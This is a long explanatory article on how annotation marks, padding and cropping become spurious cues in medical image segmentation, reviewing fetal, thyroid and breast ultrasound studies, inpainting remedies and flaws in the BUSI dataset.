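# Padding, cropping and annotation markers as spurious cues in image segmentation and other dense prediction

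## How an image artefact can become a cue for pixel-by-pixel prediction

In dense prediction, a computer vision model gives an output for every pixel of an image. In segmentation that output is a label, such as "lesion" or "healthy skin", and in depth estimation it is a distance from the camera. Models learn both tasks from images whose correct outputs are already known, and those images hold traces of how people made and handled them. For example, a sonographer may have placed small measuring crosses, called calipers, on an ultrasound image, or a programmer may have cropped a photograph to centre the lesion. Pipeline artefacts are features that come from acquiring, marking, cropping, padding or encoding an image rather than from the thing pictured. If an artefact happens to accompany the right answer in the training images, a model can come to depend on it and then fail on images without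 it. Researchers have documented this mostly in models that put one label on a whole image. Models that label every pixel can do it too, although there seemed to be good reason to think they could not.

### What a segmentation network does to an image

Most of the computation in a typical segmentation network is convolution. A convolution slides a small grid of learned weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, which is the input to the next layer. Because the kernel is the same at every position, shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount and changes nothing else, a property called translation equivariance.

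With 3×3 kernels, each value in the first feature map depends on a 3×3 patch of the image. Each value in the second depends on a 5×5 patch, and the patch keeps growing with depth. The part of the input that can affect one output pixel is called that pixel's receptive field. In a deep network, the receptive field is wide enough that a mark some distance from a pixel can influence that pixel's predicted label.

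A kernel can't be centred on the outermost pixels of an image without extending past the edge. A kernel of width *k* fits into a row of *n* pixels at only *n* − *k* + 1 positions, so every layer shrinks the image a little. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of ten layers of 5×5 kernels, which shrink a 240×240 image to 200×200, removing 30% of it. A segmentation model that did this would leave the rim of the image without labels. Models usually avoid this with zero padding, which adds a frame of zeros around the image or feature map so that the convolution keeps its size. The kernel processes those zeros exactly as it processes pixels.

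Most networks expect a fixed input size, so developers also crop and resize images, and both steps can cause errors. *SAMSEM* (2026), a study of tracing metal lines in images of computer chips, found that shrinking the images merged neighbouring lines into false short circuits. Cutting the images into small patches reduced that error but caused the model to mark the background as metal in some patches.

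Much of the work on medical segmentation uses U-Net, an architecture that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed for microscope images. Its first half, the contracting path, alternates pairs of 3×3 convolutions with a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each 2×2 block. Each pooling step halves the width and height of the map, so each remaining value summarises a wider area. The second half, the expanding path, enlarges the map step by step. At each size, it joins on the map that the contracting path produced at that size, which restores fine detail lost in pooling. A last layer turns the features at each pixel into one score per class. According to the survey *Image Segmentation Using Deep Learning* (2020), people now also use U-Net outside medicine, for instance to extract roads.

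### Scoring a mask

A model's mask for a class is the set of pixels it assigns to that class. Researchers usually compare a predicted mask with the true one using two scores. The Dice score is twice the area the masks share, divided by the sum of their areas. Intersection over union (IoU) is the shared area divided by the total area the two masks cover. With several classes, researchers often report the mean IoU over classes (mIoU).

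Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels of a 256×256 image. Model A outlines the lesion roughly, while Model B perfectly outlines only the half farther from the image border.

| | Pixels marked | Shared with lesion | Missed | Falsely marked | Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120/180 = 0.67 | 60/120 = 0.50 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100/150 = 0.67 | 50/100 = 0.50 |

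The two models' scores agree even though their faults are unrelated. Model B's fault is what we would expect from a model that has learned to avoid predicting foreground near the border. Pixel accuracy would be an even worse measure, because an empty mask gets 99.8% of the pixels in this image right but has a Dice score of zero.

### When an artefact is a shortcut

An artefact acts as a shortcut when three things hold together:

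1. In the training images, the artefact correlates with the pixel labels.
2. The trained model uses the artefact to produce its output.
3. The correlation breaks in the images on which people go on to use the model.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which arises only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. According to the survey, models often do this because training rewards low error regardless of how they achieve it. They therefore tend to use easy cues over hard ones and clean cues over noisy ones. Calipers in an ultrasound image, for example, are small, bright and sharp, while organ boundaries usually are not. However, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) argues that reliance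 on a cue depends on the history of training, and that models rely less on a cue that is visible but unreliable early on.

Researchers need to break the first condition on purpose to check the second. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow instructions, does this by swapping the cues between tasks. If task A always came with visual cue A in training, and task B with cue B, the test presents task A with cue B. An equivalent test in segmentation might use an organ without its usual caliper marks, or a lesion at the edge of the frame.

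Instead of running such a test, researchers often rely on weaker evidence. They train a small classifier to predict the artefact from a model's internal features, and if it succeeds, they infer that the model uses the artefact. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, showed that this inference is unreliable. They froze a network that detects disease in chest X-rays and trained a new final layer to predict the patient's self-reported race. The layer reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The same method gave 0.77 to 0.79 with a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 with an untrained network with random weights. Neither of those networks can have learned to use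 race in diagnosis. The classifier's success therefore shows that the information is present in the features, which is necessary for a model to use it but not sufficient.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports similar evidence from interventions inside language models. The features that a readout weighted most overlapped only weakly with those that changed the model's answers.

A mask can get worse for reasons other than a shortcut. *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation* (2026) examined a transformer, a network that uses a mechanism called attention to weigh parts of an image against each other. Of 247 test scans, 193 had to be padded with zeros to fit the input size, and the padded areas drew attention away from real tissue. A crop that needed less padding raised the number of tumours found from 219 to 225. The padding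 did harm by taking up the network's capacity, and nothing suggests that the network used it as a cue for the label "tumour" or "background".

### Where the artefacts come from

Some artefacts are marks that people add. Sonographers put text and calipers on ultrasound images, dermatologists circle suspicious moles in ink or lay a ruler beside them, and radiographers place a metal L or R next to the patient. Such marks correlate with labels because people mark what they think matters. They are also easy to see and erase.

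Traces of the device are harder to spot. Scanners and hospital protocols affect the style of an image, and if one hospital treats more cancer patients than another, that style carries information about the diagnosis. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 patient, device and protocol features in a collection of breast MRI scans and identified two dominant spurious signals, the strength of the scanner's magnetic field and the orientation of the image. Field strength affects every pixel, so it can't be cut out of the image like a ruler.

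Other artefacts arise from choices in preparing the data or building the network. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (2025) reports that when large tissue images were cut into patches, the amount of tissue in a patch correlated strongly with its tumour label. The cutting created this cue without anyone marking the images. Zero padding can add zeros between the network's layers, and because these are not in the image files, inspecting every training image would not reveal them.

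A chest tube is a physical object put in a patient to treat a collapsed lung, so it is not an artefact in this sense. It is relevant because the best measurements of how far segmentation resists misleading cues involve chest tubes.

### Why segmentation looked safe

In an old story, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces the story's many versions and concludes that it probably never happened. One reason it gives for doubting that a modern network would fail this way is that the natural next step is to ask which pixels are the tank, and a network that had learned only overall brightness could do no better than chance. Similarly, a caliper cross may indicate that an image contains a femur, but it does not give the outline needed for a mask.

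Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, showed mathematically that as labels become more precise in space, the presence of a cue becomes less informative about whether the abnormality is present within the labelled area. They also compared models that learned to detect a collapsed lung from a yes-or-no label per image, from boxes, and from pixel masks. On X-rays where a tube or a collapsed lung appeared without the other, contrary to the usual pairing, AUROC was 0.46 with image labels, 0.72 with boxes and 0.82 with masks. Hooper, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation*, ran a similar comparison on another X-ray collection and got 0.84 for segmentation and 0.58 for a classifier.

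Pixel labels therefore help substantially, but they do not fully protect a model from spurious cues. The mask-trained model of Saab and colleagues scored 0.93 on the full test set but only 0.82 on the broken pairings. Their proof assumes that the cue and the abnormality never overlap, although they note that the tip of a chest tube may lie inside the collapsed region and that the tube's position gives a clue to where the collapse is. In their skin images, the cues with the largest effects, such as hair and gel bubbles, generally overlapped the lesions most.

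Both teams scored their models by converting each mask back into a yes-or-no answer about the image, so a model that finds only a third of a collapsed lung can still get a perfect score.

In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) replied that the tank argument addresses only false positives, where a model draws a mask over nothing. The larger danger is the missed region. A model may learn to trace an organ competently yet treat the calipers as part of the evidence that the organ is there, so the mask shrinks or vanishes when they are removed. In their fetal ultrasound test, Dice scores fell in all four anatomical views after they erased the text and calipers, though Dice alone doesn't show how much of the loss was missed tissue. The omission is clearer in their skin images, where a network trained on centred lesions left out lesion tissue near the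 border. The outline argument also fails to cover this case, because a model can label a pixel "background" without tracing anything, so a cue that means "near the edge" can be enough to determine the label.

When there are several classes to confuse, a spurious cue can make a model mislabel regions as well as miss them. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, trained U-Net models to segment landbirds and waterbirds against land or water. With a balanced training set, one of their models labelled 5.7% of bird pixels as the wrong kind of bird and missed 2.6%. When background and bird type matched in 95% of the training images, wrong labels rose to 12.6% and misses only to 4.0%. The cue in this study was scenery rather than a pipeline artefact, but caliper marks that differ from organ to organ could plausibly have the same effect.

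### Overfitting and domain shift

A shortcut is easy to mistake for overfitting, in which a model memorises noise in its training images. The standard check for overfitting is to test the model on held-back images, but a shortcut passes this check because those images come from the same clinic and carry the same calipers. The score stays high until the model is tested on images from elsewhere or on images taken before the calipers were placed.

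Domain shift occurs whenever a model is given images unlike its training images, such as scans from a new scanner with lower contrast. Usually the model has learned the right features but their appearance has changed, so engineers use domain adaptation to adjust the model to the new source. Lin and colleagues argue that adaptation may not fix a model that relies on a shortcut, because the model may never have learned the relevant anatomy. They ran no adaptation experiment to test this. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) provides some support from image classification, where training on skewed data made networks encode the spurious feature and also forget the relevant one, mostly in the deeper layers.

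Shortcut learning and domain shift overlap in practice, since a change of domain often breaks a shortcut. *Causality-inspired Single-source Domain Generalization for Medical Image Segmentation* (2021) describes how image acquisition can create correlations between background objects and the target organ, which a network learns to rely on but which fail at another hospital. A drop in Dice there could come from the lost cue, the new scanner's contrast, or both. Separating these causes requires pairs of images that differ only in the artefact. Ultrasound provides such pairs because the sonographer freezes the picture before adding the calipers.

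## Calipers and text in fetal ultrasound

During a pregnancy scan, a sonographer moves a probe across the mother's abdomen and watches a live video. Screening guidelines ask for standard planes, which are fixed cross-sections of the fetus, such as the head at a given level or the full length of the thigh bone. In *Whole examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans*, Venturini, Budd and colleagues (2025) describe how the sonographer freezes the video when one of these planes comes into view, adds calipers and a text label, and saves the frame for the report. Hospitals archive these frames, and researchers draw their training images from the archives. But a model that outlines organs during the scan receives the live video, before anyone has added marks.

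The calipers and text on a fetal ultrasound frame indicate which plane it shows. To measure a head, the sonographer fits an ellipse around the skull, and to measure a femur, draws a straight line from one end of the bone to the other. A label beside each mark names the measurement. Venturini and colleagues used these labels to build their dataset. They ran text-recognition software on the frozen frames, identified each frame's plane from the words printed on it, and checked the results by hand. Software can therefore sort these images by plane without analyzing the anatomy, and a neural network trained on them could learn to do the same.

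### How much a classifier depends on the marks

Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, measured this dependence in a model that gives each third-trimester image a single label: head, abdomen, femur or "other". They trained it on 2,830 marked images from a national screening programme. On test images from the same programme, it correctly labelled 97.0% of 423 marked images but only 85.6% of 391 unmarked ones, averaged over ten runs with resampled training data.

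They then erased the marks from the training images and retrained the model. In their images, the calipers and labels inside the cone-shaped field of view were always yellow, while tissue is grey. They selected the yellow pixels by hue, saturation and brightness, and widened the selection slightly to catch the edges of the marks. They also blacked out everything outside the field of view, where the scanner prints grey and blue text. They compared six replacements for the yellow marks.

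| Replacement for the marks | How it works | Accuracy on unmarked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | Marks stay in the training images | 85.6% |
| Black box | A black rectangle covers each mark | 91.7% |
| Noise | Random values match the average brightness nearby | 92.9% |
| Bilinear interpolation | Values blend between the pixels around the gap | 93.7% |
| Fast marching | The fill works inward from the edge of the gap, averaging known neighbours | 93.8% |
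| U-Net | A network redraws the image without marks | 93.8% |
| GAN | A generative network, trained on images with pasted-on marks, redraws the image | 92.7% |

The 11-point gap between marked and unmarked images overstates the effect of the marks. Sonographers measure the frames they consider good enough, so the unmarked images were worse to begin with. On a quality scale from 0 to 10, the marked head images averaged 3.8 and the unmarked ones 2.9, with similar differences for abdomens and femurs. Even a model that ignored the marks would probably be less accurate on the unmarked images.

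The rise from 85.6% to about 94% is better evidence, because only the training images changed and the test images stayed the same. It suggests the marks caused roughly eight of the eleven points. Mikolaj and colleagues think image quality may explain the remainder. Black boxes, which leave the position and rough shape of each mark visible, still recovered six points. The network may therefore have relied more on the details of the marks, such as the lettering, than on their position.

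Removing the marks from training images did not improve scores on images from another country. On 9,056 unmarked images from that country, the original model scored 80.5%, and the six retrained versions scored between 79.2% and 80.8%. In a second version of the experiment, 23% of the training images had never carried marks. This raised the original model's score on the foreign images to 84.7%, but erasing the marks from the other 77% lowered it to between 80.9% and 83.1%. Two of those six drops, for black boxes and the U-Net, were statistically significant.

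The foreign images lacked marks, but they also included second-trimester scans, and 47% of them belonged to the "other" class, compared with 10% of the unmarked images from the home programme. Erasing the marks removes one shortcut but leaves these other differences. Azzam, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger failure of this kind in *Towards Whole-Study Screening for Congenital Heart Disease in Fetal Ultrasound*. They pretrained their network on frames with everything outside the field of view blanked, yet its AUROC fell from 0.985 on their own data to 0.513 on data from another institution. Correcting for domain shift by matching the statistics of the network's features between the two sources raised the AUROC to 0.944, without any further removal of marks.

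### From naming the plane to outlining the organs

Lin and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Mikolaj's, studied the same question in segmentation. They used 3,775 third-trimester images showing 13 anatomical structures in four views: the fetal head, abdomen and femur, and the mother's cervix. A doctor outlined the structures and an experienced colleague checked the outlines. The team trained DTU-Net, a variant of U-Net, on 80% of the images and kept 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

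They scored the model twice on the test images, first as the hospital had stored them and then with the text and calipers removed by inpainting, following Mikolaj and colleagues. The table gives the average Dice score (0 to 100) and the standard deviation across images.

| View | With marks | Marks erased | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.0 ± 5.1 | 70.9 ± 8.2 | 6.1 |
| Abdomen | 82.1 ± 6.6 | 78.9 ± 7.7 | 3.2 |
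| Femur | 93.8 ± 1.8 | 91.8 ± 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Cervix | 76.3 ± 4.1 | 71.8 ± 4.9 | 4.5 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for these drops if the roughly 378 test images were evenly divided among the views, though Lin and colleagues don't report how many each view had. With an even split, each average would rest on about 94 images, the standard error of each drop would be about one point or less, and every drop would be at least three standard errors. None of the drops exceeds the standard deviation of the scores on the erased images, and the abdomen's drop is only about half the standard deviation on the marked ones. But the standard deviation describes how much images differ from one another, and an average over many images is far more certain than a single score. A proper test would use the change in each image's score, which Lin and colleagues did not publish.

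The femur scores seem to have fallen unevenly. Their average fell by only two points while their standard deviation nearly tripled, which would happen if most masks barely changed and a few became much worse.

### Did the erasing do the damage?

Lin and colleagues concluded that the model had used the marks as shortcuts. The test-set scores alone don't establish this, because inpainting changes the picture as well as removing the marks. Calipers usually sit on the edge of the structure being measured, so inpainting replaces the pixels a model needs to place its outline, and this model had not been trained on inpainted pixels. Even a model that didn't use the calipers at all might score a few points lower on the inpainted images.

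The team's second experiment avoids this problem. They collected 110 screen recordings of examinations at one hospital. In 100 of them the sonographer found the head, abdomen and femur in turn, and in the other ten, the cervix. For each frozen picture, the first frame has no marks and the last has all of them. Both frames show the same tissue, and nobody has erased anything from either. The model's masks still fluctuated as the sonographer added marks.

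To measure this, Lin and colleagues computed the Dice score between the model's masks on the first and last frames. They did the same for a second model, which they had trained on images with the marks erased.

| View | Agreement, model trained on marked images | Agreement, model trained on erased images |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 89.1 ± 14.9 | 98.4 ± 1.3 |
| Abdomen | 94.8 ± 12.6 | 98.5 ± 1.9 |
| Femur | 91.5 ± 19.6 | 95.4 ± 8.9 |
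| Cervix | 82.4 ± 10.1 | 97.0 ± 1.2 |

These scores measure how closely the model's masks with and without the marks match each other, not how accurate they are. No doctor's outline is used in the calculation, so a model that drew the same wrong shape twice would score 100. The second model's 98.4 for the head means that its mask hardly changed when the marks appeared. That mask may or may not have been accurate, and the paper's tables don't compare the second model's masks with the doctor's outlines. Lin and colleagues call the second model "better and far more stable", but this experiment supports only the claim about stability.

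The two experiments largely make up for each other's limitations. The recordings show that real marks change the model's output without any inpainting, but they can't show whether the mask was better before or after the marks appeared. The test set shows that masks fit the doctor's outlines better with the marks present, although inpainting may account for part of the difference. Reliance on the marks explains both results. A more direct test would have an expert outline each frozen frame once and score both masks against that outline.

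Agreement on the femur masks in the recordings averaged 91.5, with a standard deviation of 19.6. Because no score can exceed 100, small variations in every mask can't produce that much spread. If 4% of recordings had no overlap and the rest agreed at 95, the average would be about 91 and the standard deviation about 19. The true distribution may be different, but it must include some very low scores. This fits the missed regions that Lin and colleagues warn about.

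The evidence is stronger for some views than for others. Assuming the two models' scores are independent, the gain in agreement for the femur is less than twice its standard error. The femur also had the smallest drop on the test set. The cervix has only ten recordings, but its gain of nearly 15 points is more than four times its standard error.

The experiments are limited in what they can explain because Lin and colleagues don't say whether they erased the marks from the recorded frames before showing them to the second model. If they did, its two inputs would have been nearly identical, and high agreement would be expected almost regardless of how they had trained it. If they left the marks in, the result is good evidence that training on erased images made the model insensitive to them.

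Lin and colleagues also erased text and calipers together, so their results can't distinguish between two ways the model might use the marks. A label in the corner can only indicate which structure to expect, while a caliper on the skull also marks where the skull ends, which would directly help the model draw its outline. They attribute the shortcut to the marks and structures always appearing together, which is consistent with both uses.

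### What inpainting leaves behind

Inpainting is also the usual remedy, so its side effects matter beyond this one experiment. Mikolaj and colleagues give a good reason for using old images instead of collecting new ones without marks. National screening archives are much larger, and researchers can link them to records of patients' later outcomes. For a rare abnormality, these archives may be the only source with enough examples to train a model.

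The simplest side effect is that the marks' colour leaks into the fill. Fast marching builds the new pixels from those around the gap, so any yellow rim the mask missed spreads inward. *Combining Bayesian and Deep Learning Methods for the Delineation of the Fan* (2021) describes avoiding this by turning every coloured pixel a random shade of grey before filling.

A second problem is that the repair may remain visible. Mikolaj and colleagues found that several of their methods left traces showing where the marks had been. A model could learn to use these traces instead of the marks. *Improved cystic hygroma detection from prenatal imaging using ultrasound-specific self-supervised representation learning* (December 2025) justified a different fill, which treats the spread of pixel values as a fluid flow, on the grounds that it adds no artificial patterns that could bias a model. It argues that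 the method is widely used and preserves local texture, but that doesn't rule out a bias. If sonographers measured the abnormal fetuses more often than the healthy ones, for example, repaired patches would be more common in abnormal images, and even a faint trace could predict the diagnosis.

Methods that generate a whole new image can also change tissue that the marks didn't cover. *Echo-DM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this using about 20,000 pairs of marked and clean versions of real ultrasound images, which cover many organs and include obstetric scans. It compared restored images with the clean originals using structural similarity, on which identical images score 1. A version of the image generator Stable Diffusion scored 0.71 in the marked regions when another network had to find the marks, and 0.75 when it was given their exact location. It scored only 0.90 over the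 full image, partly because it had altered the background. It also blurred the texture and sometimes added artefacts.

Wang and colleagues' method copies the background from the original image wherever it can. It reached 0.99 over the full image but only 0.83 in the marked regions. They acknowledge that when marks cover a large area or overlap subtle anatomy, the surrounding pixels may not determine what was underneath. Their comparison doesn't include the simpler fills that Mikolaj and colleagues tested, most of which leave the background unchanged, so we can't use these numbers to work out how much inpainting lowered Lin and colleagues' Dice scores.

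For segmentation, the worst case is a mark drawn along the boundary. *Improving the Segmentation Accuracy of Ovarian-Tumor Ultrasound Images Using Image Inpainting* deals with yellow lines on ovarian lesions, where the inpainting network has to reconstruct the lesion's edge as well as its texture. A segmentation model trained on the inpainted images therefore learns partly from an edge that another network generated. The choice of retouching method can also make a large difference. In *Texture Synthesis Based Thyroid Nodule Detection From Medical Ultrasound Images*, a detector's precision score on marker-free images was 69 when its training images had been retouched by hand and 84 when they had been retouched by software.

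Where hospitals have kept the examination video, researchers can avoid inpainting. *SonoNet* (2016), which introduced a network for recognising standard planes, describes how to find the video frame that differs least from a saved image. Venturini and colleagues tested their measuring networks on such unmarked copies of the frames that sonographers had chosen. The networks' measurements differed from the sonographer's by 2.7% for head circumference and 4.7% for femur length, compared with 1.8% and 2.9% between two human observers. The networks were less consistent than people on single frames, but they could find the anatomy without caliper marks.

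### Was the problem obvious?

Lin and colleagues presented their study at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing that publishes its reviews. One reviewer scored it 2 out of 6 and recommended rejection because both the shortcuts and their remedies seemed obvious. This reviewer said that marks burned into training images would worry them, though perhaps not everyone. A second reviewer agreed that such biases were well known but said the community kept ignoring them.

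In their reply, Lin and colleagues cited the tank argument as a sign that the risk was not obvious, and admitted they had once accepted it themselves. They also cited three fetal segmentation papers, from 2021 to 2023, as evidence that removing calipers was not standard practice. Another question from review was which parts of the image the model was using. They answered it with a saliency map, which marks the areas that most influence the output, and said it showed the model using the calipers and text. The first reviewer raised the score to 3, still a weak reject, and conceded the problem might be more widespread than it had seemed. The conference accepted the paper.

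The reviewer was right that the risk was already known in classification. In 2016, the SonoNet team had inpainted the sonographers' annotations to stop their network from learning them. But a classifier's ability to read annotations doesn't show how much performance a segmentation model loses without them, and there was still no settled practice by July 2024, when Ferreira, Simões and colleagues published *Ensemble learning for fetal ultrasound and maternal–fetal data*. They explained that they had kept the calipers because removing them would alter the original images, and they cited another group that had seen no discernible effect from calipers on its model.

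Keeping the marks was less risky in their case. They were predicting whether a woman would deliver vaginally or by caesarean section after induced labour, and sonographers take the same routine measurements in both groups, so the marks were unlikely to correlate with the outcome. The team also shrank the images to 80×80 pixels, which would make most text unreadable. Their image models did little better than guessing, with AUROC between 0.46 and 0.55, so a shortcut could have inflated their performance very little. These reasons don't apply to segmentation, where the marks sit on the structure that the model has to outline.

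More recent fetal studies often remove the marks as a precaution. *Deep Learning Analysis of Prenatal Ultrasound for Identification of Ventriculomegaly* (2025), on enlarged fluid spaces in the fetal brain, reports inpainting calipers, arrows and labels. *Self-Supervised Ultrasound Representation Learning for Renal Anomaly Prediction in Prenatal Imaging* (2025) reports removing coloured overlays to avoid leaking class-specific indicators, then checking every image by hand. Both are classification studies, and removing the marks doesn't measure how they would have affected the results if left in.

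As of December 2026, no one appears to have directly replicated the fetal segmentation experiment. The closest follow-up is a detection test by Wang and colleagues, who trained models on different versions of their ultrasound images and evaluated every model on the same clean test set. Models trained on marked images located their targets less accurately than models trained on clean ones, and training on images restored by *Echo-DM* closed much of the gap. Because the test images had never been inpainted, damage from erasing marks can't explain the loss. However, the models drew boxes around their targets, so the test doesn't measure how much of an organ's outline a segmentation model would miss.

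## Calipers, ink and rulers in other medical image collections

Sonographers measure thyroid nodules (lumps in the gland) much as they measure fetal bones, by placing one or two pairs of calipers on opposite edges of the nodule. The marks stay in the saved image. Lin and colleagues treated marks like these as a fault in the training data, but Buda and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning-Based Segmentation of Nodules in Thyroid Ultrasound*, used them to help a network outline the nodule.

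### How much of an outline the calipers give away

Buda and colleagues used data for 1,278 nodules to try two methods. In the first, software converts the calipers on each image into an approximate mask, and the network trains only on these masks, so nobody has to outline a nodule by hand. In the second, the network trains on manual outlines and also receives automatic guidance from the calipers. For comparison, the team trained a network on manual outlines alone.

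| Masks used for training | Guidance from calipers | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate, from calipers | No | 85.1% |
| Manual | No | 90.4% |
| Manual | Yes | 93.1% |

Two pairs of calipers determine a nodule's position, length, width and tilt. An ellipse through the four points would fit a smooth oval nodule well but cut across the bumps of an irregular one. These measurements seem to capture most of the information in a mask, since training on caliper-derived masks came within 5.3 points of training on manual ones. Calipers also help a network trained on manual outlines. Caliper guidance reduced the shortfall from a perfect score by more than a quarter, from 9.6 points to 6.9, and the guided network needed fewer manually outlined cases to match the unguided one. This comparison may understate how much calipers help, because a network without explicit guidance can still use any calipers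 visible in its images.

The fetal experiments did not show whether a network benefits from the calipers themselves or only from the text that names the structure. In thyroid images, at least, the calipers can help a network place the boundary without text.

A model can legitimately use caliper marks if a person will always have placed them before it runs. With the commercial thyroid program used in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Study for Performance Evaluation of High-Risk Thyroid Ultrasound*, operators entered the four end points of a nodule's axes, the program calculated the contour, and three experienced clinicians corrected it where necessary. The marks are always available to that program because they are part of its input. Calipers can also reasonably be used only to make training masks, as long as someone erases them from the training images. But a model that has to find nodules during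 a live scan can't depend on marks that don't exist yet. A model meant to check the sonographer's measurement shouldn't use the calipers either, because it would partly be copying that measurement.

### What happens when the marks are missing

In *Texture Synthesis Based Thyroid Nodule Detection From Medical Ultrasound Images*, Yao and colleagues measured how much relying on marks in thyroid images harms nodule detection. They trained a detector to draw boxes around nodules, using 1,791 marked images from a hospital archive. They then tested it on 668 unmarked images and on copies to which clinicians had added marks, so the two test sets differ only in the marks. The table gives mean average precision, a detection score out of 100. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.4.

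| Training images | Tested with marks | Tested without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks left in | 98.0 | 24.1 |
| Marks erased by hand | 65.2 | 69.2 |
| Marks erased by an inpainting network | 80.7 | 84.3 |
| Decoy marks added, some real ones erased | 95.5 | 72.6 |

The detector trained on marked images found 98% of nodules when the marks were present and 41% when they were absent. A team that tested it only on archive images would have measured 98% and missed the drop.

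The decoys were groups of two or four fake marks placed away from any nodule, so that a mark no longer guaranteed a nodule nearby. They helped a lot, but the detector still scored 23 points higher with marks than without.

This is the largest caliper effect in any of these studies, but it probably overstates the risk for segmentation. The marks usually touch the sides of the smallest rectangle around the nodule, which is almost exactly the box the detector has to draw. A mask requires more than a box, so a segmentation network has more reason to learn what the tissue looks like.

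Marks can also change the output of a model that was never trained on them. In *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening*, Lu, She and colleagues (2025) erased the marks from their liver images before training. Leaving the marks in the test images significantly improved the sensitivity and overall accuracy of lesion detection, but reduced accuracy on the separate task of telling benign from malignant lesions. The researchers think the marks guided the detector to the lesion. The network may have responded to marks it never saw in training because erasing them left faint traces around lesions, which it learned, or because bright crosses make any spot look more like a lesion. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

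### The BUSI breast images

*Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) calls BUSI, a public collection, the most frequently used benchmark for segmenting breast lesions in ultrasound. BUSI has 780 images from a hospital in Cairo, with expert masks for the lesions. In a *Letter to the Editor* of the journal that published BUSI, Pawłowska, Karwat and Żołek (2023) reported serious faults in the collection. They used software to search every pair of images for a geometric transformation that would turn one into the other, then checked all the images by eye. They found that 155 images were copies of others, and some copies had noticeably different masks. Another 70 showed the armpit instead of the breast, and at least 19 had a doubtful diagnosis because copies of the same image had different diagnoses.

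They also counted the marks.

| | Benign | Malignant | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 437 | 210 | 133 | 780 |
| With measurement marks | 96 (22%) | 31 (15%) | 0 | 127 |
| With text | 101 (23%) | 20 (10%) | 5 (4%) | 126 |

No normal image in BUSI has measurement marks, so a caliper always means there is a lesion to outline, which meets the first condition for a shortcut. But only about a fifth of the lesion images have calipers, so a network must also learn to find lesions without them. The pressure to rely on marks should therefore be weaker than in the fetal images, where marks and structures appeared together. Avoiding the problem altogether means discarding about half the collection. By the letter's count, removing the copies and other faulty images leaves at most 529, and then removing those with annotations leaves 399.

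Checking by eye is impractical for hospital archives with hundreds of thousands of images. Bunnell, Hung and colleagues (2024), in *BUSClean*, describe open-source software that does much of the sorting. It flags images that are mostly black or that use special scan modes, detects two views saved side by side, crops to the scanned area and reads the printed text. To find calipers, it works as follows:

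1. It blacks out the outer 15% of the image on every side, where menus and text could pass for calipers.
2. It applies filters that pick out edges, and thickens the result.
3. It draws a box around each connected shape and counts the shape as a caliper if the box measures between 10 and 70 pixels in height and width.

On 430 images from clinics in Hawaii, the software found calipers in 86 of the 89 images that had them and raised a false alarm on 7% of the rest. On BUSI, it found them in only 55 of 127 images, because the scanners in Cairo had joined the crosses with dotted lines and the thickened edges merged into shapes too large to count as calipers. Bunnell and colleagues added a step that looks for intersecting lines, and the number rose to 117, with false alarms on 50 of the 653 images without calipers. They tested this fix on the same images that had revealed the fault, so it may do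 less well elsewhere. Text was easier to detect, and the software found it in 89% of the BUSI images that had any.

*BUSClean* reports where the calipers are but doesn't erase them. Cropping them out rarely works either, because sonographers tend to centre the lesion, which leaves little unmarked tissue. Bunnell and colleagues warn that a segmentation network trained on such images may only fill in the boundary between calipers and never learn to locate a lesion. They add that many papers using BUSI don't mention filtering out calipers.

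### Have the marks inflated BUSI scores?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have measured how much the marks affect segmentation scores on BUSI. The average score would understate any effect on the marked images. If calipers raised the Dice score by ten points on every image that had them, the average over all lesion images would rise by only two.

In *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound using Monte Carlo Dropout*, Musah, Kalaiwo and colleagues (2025) got an average Dice score of 0.751 on the full collection and between 0.714 and 0.721 after removing duplicates in three different ways. They suggest that the full collection scored higher because copies of the same image were in both the training and validation sets. But the gap is small compared with the variation between their validation rounds, which ranged from 0.67 to 0.77 in one of the cleaned versions. The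 cleaned versions also had fewer training images, which may have lowered their scores.

A collection without marks would allow a better comparison. *Curated benchmark dataset for ultrasound based breast lesion analysis* (Pawłowska, Ćwierz-Pieńkowska and colleagues, 2024) provides one, BrEaST, whose 256 images from Polish medical centres have no measurement marks or text. Musah and colleagues also tested networks on these images. A network trained on BrEaST itself scored 0.773, while one trained on deduplicated BUSI scored 0.486.

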